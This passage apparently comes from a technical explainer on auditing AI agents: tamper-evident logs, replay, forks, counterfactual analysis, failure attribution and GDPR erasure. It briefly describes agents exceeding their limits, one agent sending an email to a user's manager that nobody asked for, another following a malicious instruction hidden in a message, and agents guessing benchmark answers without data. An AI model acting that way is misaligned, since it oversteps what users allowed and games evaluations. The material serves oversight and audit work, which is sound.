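The model is exempt during the original run because nobody can make it give the same answer every time. Replay uses its recorded response instead. ActiveGraph does not check the code against the contract in advance. A behaviour that reads the clock runs normally and passes permissive replay. Only strict replay exposes it, by reporting the first event that differs. An operator who never runs strict replay may therefore not discover for months that the logs can't reproduce the agent's work.

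The worked example is an investigation of three companies for an investor. It produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a graph with 93 objects and 76 relations. A reader can trace a claim about one company's revenue back to the document it came from and the model call that produced it. Anyone can run the example offline in under thirty seconds and get an identical log. However, the responses come from files shipped with the software, so the example shows that the code is deterministic when its inputs are fixed. It doesn't test replaying a year-old log from a live service.

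Nakajima also acknowledges that ActiveGraph has no snapshots yet, so it would replay a run of a million events in full, and that the design doesn't specify how to order events when several programs write to the same log.

### ESAA's two case studies

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, uses event sourcing for software projects. The agents can't write to the project directly. They submit proposed changes in a fixed format, and a conventional program validates them, records events, writes the files and updates a projection of the task list. A verification command rebuilds the task list from the first event, hashes it and compares the hash with a stored one. This is a state rebuild, since no agent code runs again.

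In the first case study, agents built a simple website in nine tasks and 49 events, and the rebuilt state matched. In the second, four agents worked on a clinic dashboard, with 50 planned tasks and 86 events over about 15 hours. According to the abstract, both projects succeeded, but only 31 of the dashboard's 50 tasks were finished at the time of analysis. The log contains 30 completion events, so one finished task has none, perhaps because it was already complete when the log began.

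The second study also recorded less. It cut the event types from 15 to five and stopped logging file writes, on the grounds that a reader can infer them from the start and completion of a task. But a reader can infer only that an agent wrote something, not what it wrote, so replay can rebuild the task list but not the software. In Ana's log, this would be like leaving out the payment in e6 because a booking normally involves one.

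The published verification code also has a gap. It compares the hash of the rebuilt task list with the hash stored in the project file, but it never hashes the task list in that file. Someone could mark an unfinished task as done in the file without changing the stored hash, and the file would still pass verification.

ActiveGraph and ESAA both show that an agent system can be built this way. Neither study measured whether such a system helps auditors find faults faster or helps users understand their agents better.

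### Workflow engines and checkpoints

Companies already use re-execution to recover from crashes. Temporal is a workflow engine, a program that runs multi-step processes and keeps a durable history of each. Its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as an example. The main code, called the workflow, must be deterministic. Anything that interacts with the outside world, such as sending a bill or calling a language model, belongs in separate functions called activities.

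If the machine crashes halfway, another one runs the workflow code from the beginning. Temporal compares each command the code issues with the history and supplies the stored results of completed activities instead of running them again. When the code reaches the end of the history, normal execution resumes. If Ana's harness worked this way and crashed after e5, it could restart and continue to the payment without booking a second time. A crash during the payment itself would still leave it unknown whether the payment went through.

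Temporal also gives an example of how replay fails. A workflow draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer. On replay, the workflow draws 14 and skips the timer, so its next command doesn't match the history and replay can't continue.

A durable history survives crashes, but like the ordinary logs discussed in CNCF's *Bringing attestation, provenance, and tamper-evident execution history to workflows and AI agents* (2026), it is not necessarily tamper-evident. In June 2026, Dapr, another system with a workflow engine, announced optional tamper detection in version 1.18 (Dapr, 2026). Dapr's *Workflow history signing* explains that the software signs each batch of events together with a hash of the previous signature, and checks the whole chain every time it loads a workflow. If someone has altered the history of a running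 workflow, Dapr stops the workflow and marks it as failed, but keeps the altered history for investigators.

The feature is still a preview and off by default. In a standard installation, the operator also runs the authority that issues the signing keys. The signatures therefore protect against someone who can edit the database, but not against the operator.

Ordinary agent frameworks save a checkpoint, or snapshot of the run, after each step. LangGraph, a widely used framework, also offers "replay", but LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that this reruns the steps after a checkpoint, including model calls and requests to outside services, and may produce different results. If Ana's agent ran on LangGraph and a developer replayed from the checkpoint before e6, the harness could send the clinic another 20 euros. This kind of replay is useful for testing a change, but it can't establish what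 happened in October.

### What breaks replay over the years

Ana may complain about the payment a year later, after the operator's software has changed. *Uncovering the Hidden Potential of Event-Driven Architecture* (2023) summarises a study of 19 event-sourced systems, based on interviews with 25 engineers. The five main difficulties included changes to events over time and rebuilding projections.

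If the operator starts to store amounts in cents, 20 euros becomes 2000, and Ana's spending will be wrong by a factor of a hundred unless the projection's rules distinguish old events from new ones. Rewriting the old events in the new format would break the hash chain, so the operator should leave the stored bytes alone and have the program convert old events as it reads them. This requires the old schema. *Agentao* (2026), another agent harness, saves copies of its schemas to keep replay files stable across releases.

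Changes in the code affect re-execution even more. One new sentence in the system prompt changes the hash of every model request, so strict replay stops at the first request. The operator therefore has to keep a runnable copy of the old harness, with its settings and the libraries it depends on. PACE's manifest lists the exact code version and a hash of the software environment for this reason. The operator does not need the old model, because its responses are in the log. The operator does need old versions of the rules f. Given the same log, a new version that counted refused payments against the allowance would produce a different state for e4.

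Lost payloads are harder to deal with. Some logs contain only a hash of each response, and the text is kept in a separate store. If that store loses the clinic's prices from e3, re-execution stops at e3. A state rebuild can still succeed, because e3 doesn't change Ana's table. Deliberately erasing the text for privacy has the same effect.

Signatures can also become impossible to check. All of Dapr's signatures depend on a root certificate that is valid for one year by default. If the operator replaces it with one based on a new key, Dapr can no longer verify the older histories and can't sign them again. Renewing the certificate with the same key avoids this.

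Because a replay can fail for any of these reasons, a failed replay is weak evidence of tampering. An auditor should run the hash check first. If the log still matches a chain head held by an outside party, the entries are unchanged and the fault probably lies in the software or in missing data.

### What a successful replay proves

A successful state rebuild proves that the stored state follows from the log under the given rules, but not that the log is true. The same limit applies to a successful strict re-execution, which proves that the given code produces the recorded events when supplied with the recorded responses.

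If the operator deletes e4 and recomputes the hash chain, the rebuilt state still shows 20 euros spent and one email sent, because the refused payment never changed the state. Re-execution can reveal the deletion. The model's next request originally included the refusal, so without e4 the harness produces a different request, for which the log has no response. But an operator who controls the log can file the old response under the new request's hash, and the altered run will then replay without an error.

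Replaying the log reproduces any false entries in it. If the harness recorded a payment of 20 euros when the clinic took 22, every replay will show 20, and Ana will need her bank statement to find the error.

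## Answering what would have happened otherwise

Replay reproduces Ana's errand only as it happened. Suppose Ana would have preferred Tuesday and asks the operator, "What if I had allowed 50 euros?" The log contains no run with that limit, so the operator has to compute some parts of the answer, test others, and make assumptions about the rest.

### What the log can settle

The payment in e4 would have passed the spending rule because its amount, 45, is less than Ana's limit of 50. Anyone who has the log and the right version of the rule will get the same result without running a model.

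It is harder to say what the agent would have done, because Ana's limit is part of the model's input and a different limit might have changed the model's decisions. To find out, the operator needs a fork, a new run that shares the recorded events up to a chosen point and then continues differently. A fork needs fewer new model calls when the change comes late. In ActiveGraph, Nakajima's runtime, changing a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run requires new calls only from step 150 onwards. But Ana's limit is in e1, so the fork has to start there and call the model again for every decision.

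Starting the replay later would answer a different question from Ana's. The operator could keep e1 to e3 and change the result of e4 from "denied" to "paid". The model's input would then contain a limit of 30 euros and a completed payment of 45 euros. This would test what the agent does when the spending limit fails, which might interest an auditor.

The log doesn't show how the clinic would have responded to a Tuesday booking, because the agent asked for Tuesday's price but never tried to book it. Another patient may have taken the slot in the meantime.

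### Simulating the clinic

Like a replay, a fork must not use the live payment and booking tools. If the fork repeats the price query from e3, a program can return the recorded prices, since Ana's limit presumably had no effect on them. For a new request, such as booking Tuesday, someone has to supply a reply. They could write a simple rule that Tuesday is available and costs 45 euros. A language model playing the clinic could handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it would make up its answers. If the question depends on one fact, such as whether the slot was still available that morning, the operator should ask the clinic.

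If the clinic doesn't know whether the Tuesday slot was free, the operator can run the forks under both assumptions. Suppose the agent chooses Tuesday in 14 of 20 forks. Ana gets a Tuesday appointment in all 14 if the slot was free and in none if it was gone, so the unknown reply matters more than the model's behaviour. The operator should also keep each fork in its own log and label the simulated replies, so that nobody mistakes a made-up booking for a real one.

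### Why the same model answers differently

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Developers can no longer set the temperature for some models. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

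A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers sent an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

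The variation comes from rounding and shared servers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the server splits up long sums, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, those digits can decide which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper, found that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) also affect the output. The problem is worse for reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

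Providers also change their systems. OpenAI lets developers set a seed for the random draws, which makes outputs "mostly deterministic". It also returns a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI updates the model or its servers. Microsoft warns that answers can still vary when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

The model an agent used will eventually be retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 22 January 2027 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.5 on the company's own interface, and requests to retired models fail. If Ana's agent used that model in October 2026, the operator would have less than four months to run forks. After that, the operator could only test a successor, which might behave differently.

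### Deterministic inference in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the small GPU programs, called kernels, that do the sums. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with them all 1,000 answers were identical. They are slower than the standard kernels. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 42 seconds with an improved version of the batch-invariant kernels, compared with 26 seconds normally.

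Others soon built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that includes these kernels in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. vLLM, another such program, has a similar mode, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature. The mode requires particular hardware, and the developers have tested it only on certain models with published weights.

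Speed remains the main obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. Throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. The paper's method instead generates text the fast way, checks it with a deterministic calculation, and rolls back if the two disagree.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the fact that most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches padded to a fixed size, 256 in the tests. Throughput was 15 to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. With a single request, however, padding wastes so much work that CoRun can be slower than those kernels, so it suits hundreds of forks at once better than one live assistant.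 The paper includes a proof that the method is deterministic, but the practical test used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and number format stay the same.

An operator that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore make its agent's answers repeatable if it uses a deterministic mode from the start and keeps the same set-up, though this makes the agent somewhat slower. These tools don't help an operator that rents a closed model.

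Determinism also wouldn't fully answer Ana's question. A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it might choose Tuesday when she writes "up to 50 euros" and Thursday when she writes "at most 50 euros". The operator would have to try several wordings to find out whether the choice depended on the limit or the wording.

### Fourteen forks out of twenty

If the agent chooses Tuesday in 14 of 20 forks, the best estimate of its true rate is 70%, but 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it:

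(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.7), n is the number of forks (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 140 of 200 forks, it would run from 63% to 76%. Even if all 20 forks chose Tuesday, its lower end would be 84%.

The operator also needs a comparison group of forks with the old limit. In the original run the agent tried to pay for Tuesday despite the 30-euro limit, so it may often choose Tuesday whatever the limit. Suppose it chooses Tuesday in 12 of 20 forks with the old limit, compared with 14 of 20 with the higher one. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the higher limit may have had no effect. If the true rates were 60% and 70%, the operator would need roughly 350 forks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

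The interval accounts only for random variation between runs, not for the risk that the simulated clinic was unrealistic or that the provider changed the model after October.

### Causal Agent Replay

Ana may also ask what in the run caused the agent to email her manager. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses forks to test this, treating the run as a causal model. At each step k, the agent has a state s_k, which contains everything the model reads. It draws an action a_k from the model's probabilities and receives a tool result o_k. The investigator chooses a function that scores the final outcome between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the agent emailed the manager. The investigator changes one part of the run, lets the agent continue many times, and compares the outcomes.

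| Intervention | What the investigator changes | Example from Ana's errand |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Nothing, but the model decides again from the same state | The agent decides again what to do after the refusal in e4 |
| `do_action` | The agent's action | The agent tries to book Tuesday in e5 |
| `do_observation` | A tool's result | The clinic quotes 25 euros for Tuesday in e3 |
| `do_context` | The history that the model reads | Ana allows 50 euros in e1 |
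| `do_policy` | The model, from this step on | A newer model takes over after e4 |

To find the step that caused an outcome, Shah uses `do_resample` to rerun the model's decision at each step in turn. If the outcome often changes, it was not yet settled when the model reached that step.

Redrawing an early step also redraws all later ones, which can make the early step seem more important than it was. Suppose the agent emails the manager in 40% of runs like Ana's and only decides to do so at e7. If the investigator redraws the calendar query in e2, the decision at e7 is also redrawn, and the rate of emailing drops from 100% in the recorded run to about 40%. Redrawing e7 itself produces the same drop, so the calendar query seems just as important as the decision to send the email. Redrawing e8, the closing report, doesn't change the rate because the email has already been sent.

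Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the last step where redrawing the decision has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that is e7. But if the agent had already said in its plan at e5 that it would send the email, and always did what it said, the point of commitment would be e5. The rule sets no minimum effect size, so with enough runs it could pick a late step where redrawing prevents the email only one time in fifty.

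Some outcomes need two causes. Suppose the agent emails the manager only if it looks up her address at one step and decides at another that she should know. Each step seems fully responsible if the investigator redraws it and keeps the other as recorded, but seems to matter much less if the other is redrawn too. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, averages a step's contribution over all the orders in which the investigator could fix the steps as recorded.

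In one of Shah's test cases, the bad outcome occurs only if two steps both go wrong, and his figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If both are redrawn, the bad outcome has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Fixing one step in its bad state raises this to 0.3, and fixing both raises it to 1. A step therefore adds 0.21 if fixed first and 0.7 if fixed second, for an average of 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

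In another test case, the program correctly identified the second of three steps as the decisive one. However, Shah built both cases himself and knew the answers in advance. He also demonstrates the method on a customer support agent that follows a malicious instruction hidden in a message, but the agent's tools are simulated. The paper includes no real failures with independently established causes. Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation in long runs, so the program estimates them from random samples.

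### Luck, repair and cheaper searches

If an operator changes one instruction, reruns the errand and sees no email to the manager, they have learned little, because the agent might have skipped the email even with the original instruction. Luan and colleagues measured how often chance alone fixes a failure. They restarted their 536 failed web tasks up to three times without changes, and 6.9% succeeded. Fewer succeeded when the agents were first asked to reflect on their failed answer (4.3%) or when a second agent was added as critic (3.7%).

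Intervening at a carefully chosen step worked better. SymTrace used rules and a language model to find suspicious steps, such as an action that contradicted the agent's plan. It then replayed the run up to the chosen step and continued it with a repair instruction that matched the problem. This fixed 20% of the failures in a single attempt. Intervening at a random step without this evidence fixed 3.7%, so having another try explains little of the improvement. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of finding the right step from that of giving the right instruction.

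Agents may reach a correct final answer on a rerun without fixing the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents failed because the web pages they retrieved didn't contain the weather data. On a rerun they still had no data, but they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, which the benchmark scored as correct.

Testing every step with forks takes a lot of computation. For example, redrawing each step of a sixty-step run twenty times takes 1,200 partial runs. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) try to predict which events would matter most without running any forks. They trained a small statistical model on 13 features of each event, such as its position in the flow of messages, using 163,815 events from 37 groups of runs. To get the correct answers for training,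 they removed events one at a time and replayed the rest.

With five picks per run, the model found 93% of the most important events in groups it had not seen in training, and a simpler linear version found 73%. In a related comparison, random picks found 45%, so many runs must have had few events to choose from. That comparison also puts the upper limit for any method at 89%, so the 93% must come from a different calculation. Most runs were adapted from question-answering, summarisation and programming datasets, and replay was deterministic. The method could help an operator decide where to use its forks in a long run, but it predicts what happens when an event is removed, so it can't be used to answer Ana's question about a higher limit.

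### Naming the faulty step from the log alone

It would take even less work to give the log to a language model and ask where the agent went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names that exact step. Agent accuracy requires naming only the right agent, which would be trivial for Ana because she has just one.

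The usual test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people marked the step containing the mistake. Its 126 automatically generated runs average about nine steps, and its 58 hand-built runs average about 52. The table combines results from Cha and colleagues and from *FALAT* (2026), a method that guides a language model through the dependencies between steps.

| Method | Step accuracy, shorter runs | Step accuracy, longer runs |
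|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 14% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, reading the log | 39% | 19% |
| Cha and colleagues' statistical model, retrained for this test | 37% | 24% |
| *FALAT*, best configuration | 46% | 29% |

Newer models do not do better just by reading the logs. *ReCast* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on Who&When and another collection, TraceElephant. When the models went through each log step by step, their accuracy ranged from 11 to 32%, depending on the model and the set of runs. Stronger models were available in 2026 and might do better. Shah's figure of 14% for the best result on Who&When is out of date, but his main point still holds because even the best method in the table is wrong more than half the time.

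This is difficult partly because a failure may not have a single correct explanation. In Luan and colleagues' study, three trained annotators all chose the same step in only 74% of the failed runs. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer version of Who&When have several acceptable answers. An operator can use a model's suggestion to decide which step to test with forks, but shouldn't present it to Ana as the cause.

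### This run or runs like it

Forks show what would usually happen if Ana allowed 50 euros, but not what would have happened on that particular morning, with the same random draws in the model. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) stresses this distinction. Researchers reserve the term "counterfactual" for the question about the particular run.

To answer it, they keep the luck fixed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the random draw in a form that makes this possible:

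chosen token = the token v with the highest value of log p(v) + U_v

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, and U_v is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. This method produces tokens with exactly the usual probabilities. If someone changes the prompt but keeps the numbers U_v, only the probabilities p(v) change.

Suppose Ana's agent chooses a day with a single token. With the limit of 30 euros, it chooses Tuesday with a probability of 0.6 and Thursday with 0.4. With 50 euros, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so in new forks the agent would choose Tuesday 70% of the time. But in the recorded run it chose Tuesday in e4, and the higher limit makes Tuesday more likely, so with the same random numbers it would certainly choose Tuesday again.

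Suppose Ana asks about a limit of 20 euros, which lowers Tuesday's probability to 0.3. New forks would choose Tuesday 30% of the time. The recorded run would still have chosen Tuesday with probability 0.3/0.6, or 50%, because half of the random draws that led to Tuesday at 0.6 would still do so at 0.3.

Few operators are likely to have recorded these random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* describes a method for inferring possible values from the text the model produced. This method gives the operator a range of answers for that run, but it needs the model's full probabilities, which a closed model's provider may not reveal.

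The method also relies on an untestable assumption about how tokens are drawn. Other ways of drawing them give the same probabilities but different answers about a particular run, and repeating the run can't reveal which is right. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the method always makes the original token more likely than it would be in a new run. This can keep the word the same while changing the decision. If the agent chose Tuesday when the clinic listed it as option 1, and the fork lists it as option 2, the method still favours "1", which now means Thursday. Shah considered sharing random numbers between forks but left it for later work because it is difficult once the texts diverge.

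### Wording the answers

The wording should tell Ana whether an answer comes from a calculation, a test or an assumption.

| Basis of the answer | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Recomputed rule | "With a limit of 50 euros, the spending check would have accepted the payment of 45 euros." |
| Forks | "In 20 test runs with a limit of 50 euros, the agent chose Tuesday 14 times. Its true rate is probably between 48% and 85%." |
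| Simulated reply | "The tests assumed that the clinic still had a free slot on Tuesday. The record doesn't show whether it did." |
| Redrawn decision | "When the agent decided again after paying, it emailed your manager in 8 of 20 test runs." |
| Step named from the log alone | "A model that read the log suspects a mistake in e5. Nobody has tested this." |
| Question about this particular run | "The tests show what the agent usually does. They can't show what it would have done that morning." |

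The operator should use "would have" without a qualification only in the first answer. With any result from forks, the operator should give the model version and the date of the tests. If the original model is no longer available, the answer should begin with that fact, for example "The model your agent used in October is no longer available, so these tests used its successor."

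## Deleting personal data without breaking the record

Replays and forks need the full text of every event, so an operator has good reason to keep everything, but the people who appear in that text may want it deleted. Ana's log contains her free times (e2), her dental clinic (e3 to e6) and her manager's address (e7). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure under certain conditions. Both Ana and her manager have that right, even though the manager has never used the agent.

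If the operator deletes e7 outright, nobody can recompute h_7, and a lawful deletion looks like tampering. Sharif's format replaces a deleted entry with a tombstone that keeps the entry's identifier, time and original hash, and checking programs accept the break there. An auditor can still verify the other entries and see what type of entry was deleted. But the operator writes the tombstone, including the reason for the deletion. The operator could therefore replace e4, the refused payment, with a tombstone that cites the GDPR, and the rest of the chain would still verify.

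### Chaining a commitment instead of the data

A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. If the log uses commitments, the chain never contains the personal data in the first place. The harness records e7 like this:

1. It splits the event into a header m_7 (number, type and time) and a payload p_7 (Ana's name, the manager's address and the text of the email).
2. It draws a random 32-byte value r_7, called a salt.
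3. It computes the commitment c_7 = H(r_7 || canon(p_7)).
4. It chains only the header and the commitment: h_7 = H(h_6 || canon(m_7) || c_7).
5. It keeps p_7 and r_7 in a separate payload store.

An auditor who needs to read e7 receives p_7 and r_7, recomputes c_7 and compares it with the recorded value. The operator can't substitute a different email, because it would have to find another payload and salt with the same hash. To erase e7, the operator deletes p_7 and r_7. The chain still verifies because it contains neither.

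The salt is there because short or predictable data is easy to guess. If the chain contained a bare hash of the manager's address, and Ana's company had 500 employees whose addresses follow the same pattern, anyone could hash all 500 in a moment and see which one matches. Payment amounts are also easy to guess, because there are only 100,000 possible amounts from one cent to 1,000 euros. With the salt, a guesser would also have to find 32 random bytes, which is infeasible. The operator has to keep the salt secret and delete it along with the payload. If a copy of the salt survives in a backup, guessing becomes possible again.

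Sharif's draft recommends that a tombstone keep a plain SHA-256 fingerprint of the deleted content, if the entry had one. Someone who can guess the content can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the results, even if the hash is irreversible, as the draft describes it. This might work for a payment to a known clinic, though a long email would be hard to guess. The tombstone also keeps any original signature, and if the rest of the entry is predictable, anyone with the public key can test guesses against the signature too.

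The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, is more cautious. According to its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), unsalted hashes generally do not protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain, and even a salted hash counts as personal data. Once the operator deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the salt never leaked and nobody has broken the hash function.

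The EDPB has fewer reservations about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. The best-known example is the Pedersen commitment, computed modulo a large prime:

C = g^m · u^r

Here m is a number computed from the payload, r is a secret random number, and g and u are public constants. For every possible m, some r gives the same C, so once r is gone, C fits every possible email equally well. But anyone who worked out which power of g equals u could pass off a different email as the original. A future quantum computer might make this possible, which would weaken the evidence but not Ana's privacy.

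After the operator erases e7's payload, an auditor can still verify that the log had eight events, that e7 was an email sent at a certain time, and that nobody has changed the other seven. The auditor can't find out who received the email or whether Ana had asked for it, and so can't tell whether e7 broke a rule against unrequested emails. Strict re-execution stops at e7, as it does at any lost payload, but a state rebuild still counts one email because the type is in the header.

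Personal data can also survive elsewhere in the log. If every header names Ana as the customer, the chain permanently shows when her agent was at work. The operator should use a new random identifier for each errand and keep the list linking them to Ana in deletable storage. Less obviously, a log of full prompts repeats the manager's address in the prompt that led to e8, because the harness typically sends the model the whole history with each request. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it from later events avoids this repetition.

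### Destroying the key instead of the data

Deleting a payload is difficult when months of backups contain copies of it. The harness can instead encrypt p_7 and r_7 under a new random key and keep all such keys in a small separate store. When the operator destroys the key for e7, every copy of that payload becomes unreadable, including those in backups. An auditor can then verify exactly as much as if the operator had deleted the payload itself. A surviving copy of the key would undo the erasure, so the operator should keep backups of the key store only briefly.

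The EDPB describes this method but cautions that encrypted data is still personal data and stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption. An operator should therefore not publish encrypted payloads on a blockchain, where attackers with better tools could still retrieve them in twenty years.

The operator also has to decide how much data each key covers. One key per customer works well when Ana closes her account. But if only her manager asks for erasure, destroying that key would also erase the rest of Ana's history. One key per event lets the operator erase e7 alone.

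In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) calls a simpler method "crypto-erasure". aiAuthZ is a gateway that checks each tool call against rules the agent can't change and records its decisions in a hash chain. It encrypts all payloads under one master key. After a set period, it clears the encrypted payloads, marks their rows as redacted and adds a redaction entry to the chain. The chain still verifies because the hashes cover digests of the content rather than the encrypted text.

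Kodathala says the payloads then become unrecoverable. This is true of the live database, but the master key still exists, so anyone with that key and an old backup could read them. The digests also remain, and Kodathala mentions no salt, so short payloads may be guessable. aiAuthZ also issues receipts as QR codes, which contain identifiers and are designed to survive forwarding and screenshots, and redacting the log doesn't remove those copies. Recording each redaction in the chain is worth copying, because it lets an auditor distinguish a declared erasure from an unexplained gap.

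### Disclosing one event or one field

An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand doesn't need to read the other 997. Agent Flight Recorder, the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, encrypts each payload under a key that it computes in two steps:

K_t = HKDF(master secret, batch t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event i)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from other keys. The operator gives the auditor only the three event keys. The auditor decrypts those payloads, compares their hashes with the event records and uses Merkle proofs to confirm that the records belong to the anchored log. The three keys don't help decrypt any other event's payload. But anyone who obtains K_t, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

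This arrangement is a poor fit for erasure because an operator that deletes the key for e7 can compute it again from the master secret. To erase single events by destroying keys, an operator needs independent random keys, which take more work to manage.

Sometimes even one event reveals too much. In a dispute over the fee, the clinic needs to see that e6 was a payment of 20 euros, but not that Ana would have paid 30. The harness can prepare for this by computing a separate commitment for each field, with its own salt, and hashing these commitments together. The operator then gives the clinic the amount, its salt and the commitments to the other fields. The clinic recomputes the commitment to the whole event and checks it against the signed root. Without separate salts, the clinic could find Ana's limit by trying every plausible amount.

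These proofs show that the disclosed data is authentic, but not that the operator selected it fairly. An operator could disclose e6, a payment within the limit, and withhold e4. An auditor should therefore see all the headers and choose which events to open. No one can replay the run from a few disclosed fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave a stronger method for future work: a zero-knowledge proof, which could show that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event's payload.

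### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

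As Zhao reports, the logging requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Sharif's draft still gives the old date of August 2026. Ana's assistant is probably not a high-risk system. If it isn't, these articles do not require its operator to keep a log.

The GDPR applies regardless of the system's risk class under the AI Act. Under Article 15, Ana can ask the operator whether it holds data about her, get a copy and learn who received it. She might discover the email to her manager this way. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so the operator may have to withhold some details about them. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased without undue delay in certain cases, such as when the operator no longer needs it. Exceptions cover data that the law requires the operator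 to keep and data needed for legal claims. During a dispute with the clinic, the operator could probably justify keeping e6, but keeping the manager's address would be harder to justify.

The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If a blockchain wasn't designed to allow deletion, complying may mean deleting the whole chain. The EDPB also advises against assuming that data may stay for as long as the chain exists, and recommends other tools where such strong integrity is unnecessary. A later entry can sometimes satisfy a request for correction, even though the error remains visible. The EDPB's guidelines are written for blockchains shared among several parties. Chains that one organisation runs for itself are partly out of scope, although the EDPB says the same safeguards could be useful there.

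None of these duties requires hash chains, signatures or anchors. An operator could meet the AI Act's logging requirements with an ordinary database if it records the right events and keeps them long enough.

Technical standards may become more specific. Zhao cites AIMS, an IETF working-group draft on agent authorization that requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The requirement binds only those who choose to implement the draft. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log limited to those fields would have omitted the manager's address, but nobody could use it to check whether e7 went to someone Ana had named.

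Two other projects deal directly with logging: ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The "pr" marks a draft European standard. In September 2026, Zhao described standards bodies as still drafting guidance on logging, so an operator should check the current stage of each project before building to it. Even a finished European standard would be voluntary. A system that follows one the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but a provider can show that it meets them in other ways.

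### Who should hold the record

| Holder | Advantage | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The operator can't alter or erase her copy | Her errands and other people's data, if someone steals her phone |
| Operator | It can answer questions and handle erasure requests in one place | All customers' errands, to its staff and to intruders |
| Independent keeper with hashes only | It can expose later changes without reading any payload | How often the operator's agents are active |
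| Independent keeper with full payloads | The evidence survives if the operator loses or destroys its copy | Calendars, clinics and emails, to a second company |

Erasure by key destruction makes this choice more important because a dishonest operator could use it to hide evidence quickly. The operator could destroy the key for e7 and record the loss as an erasure request. An anchor wouldn't recover the email, so Bindschaedler and colleagues call for a separate arrangement to keep payloads and keys available. At a minimum, the operator should keep proof of each erasure request and suspend erasure of the relevant events during a dispute, as far as the law allows.

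For a personal assistant, the operator could reasonably hold the payloads and keys, send Ana a full copy after each errand, and send an outside witness only the signed root. Ana's copy protects her against a false claim of erasure, but it also keeps the manager's address on her phone after the operator has erased it. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the manager probably couldn't force Ana to delete it.

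Whether the witness holds personal data depends on its role. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for consultation, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. A witness with no realistic way to connect a root to Ana might therefore hold anonymous data. But if it processes the roots on the operator's behalf, the EDPB assesses them from the operator's perspective, so they could be personal data for the witness too.

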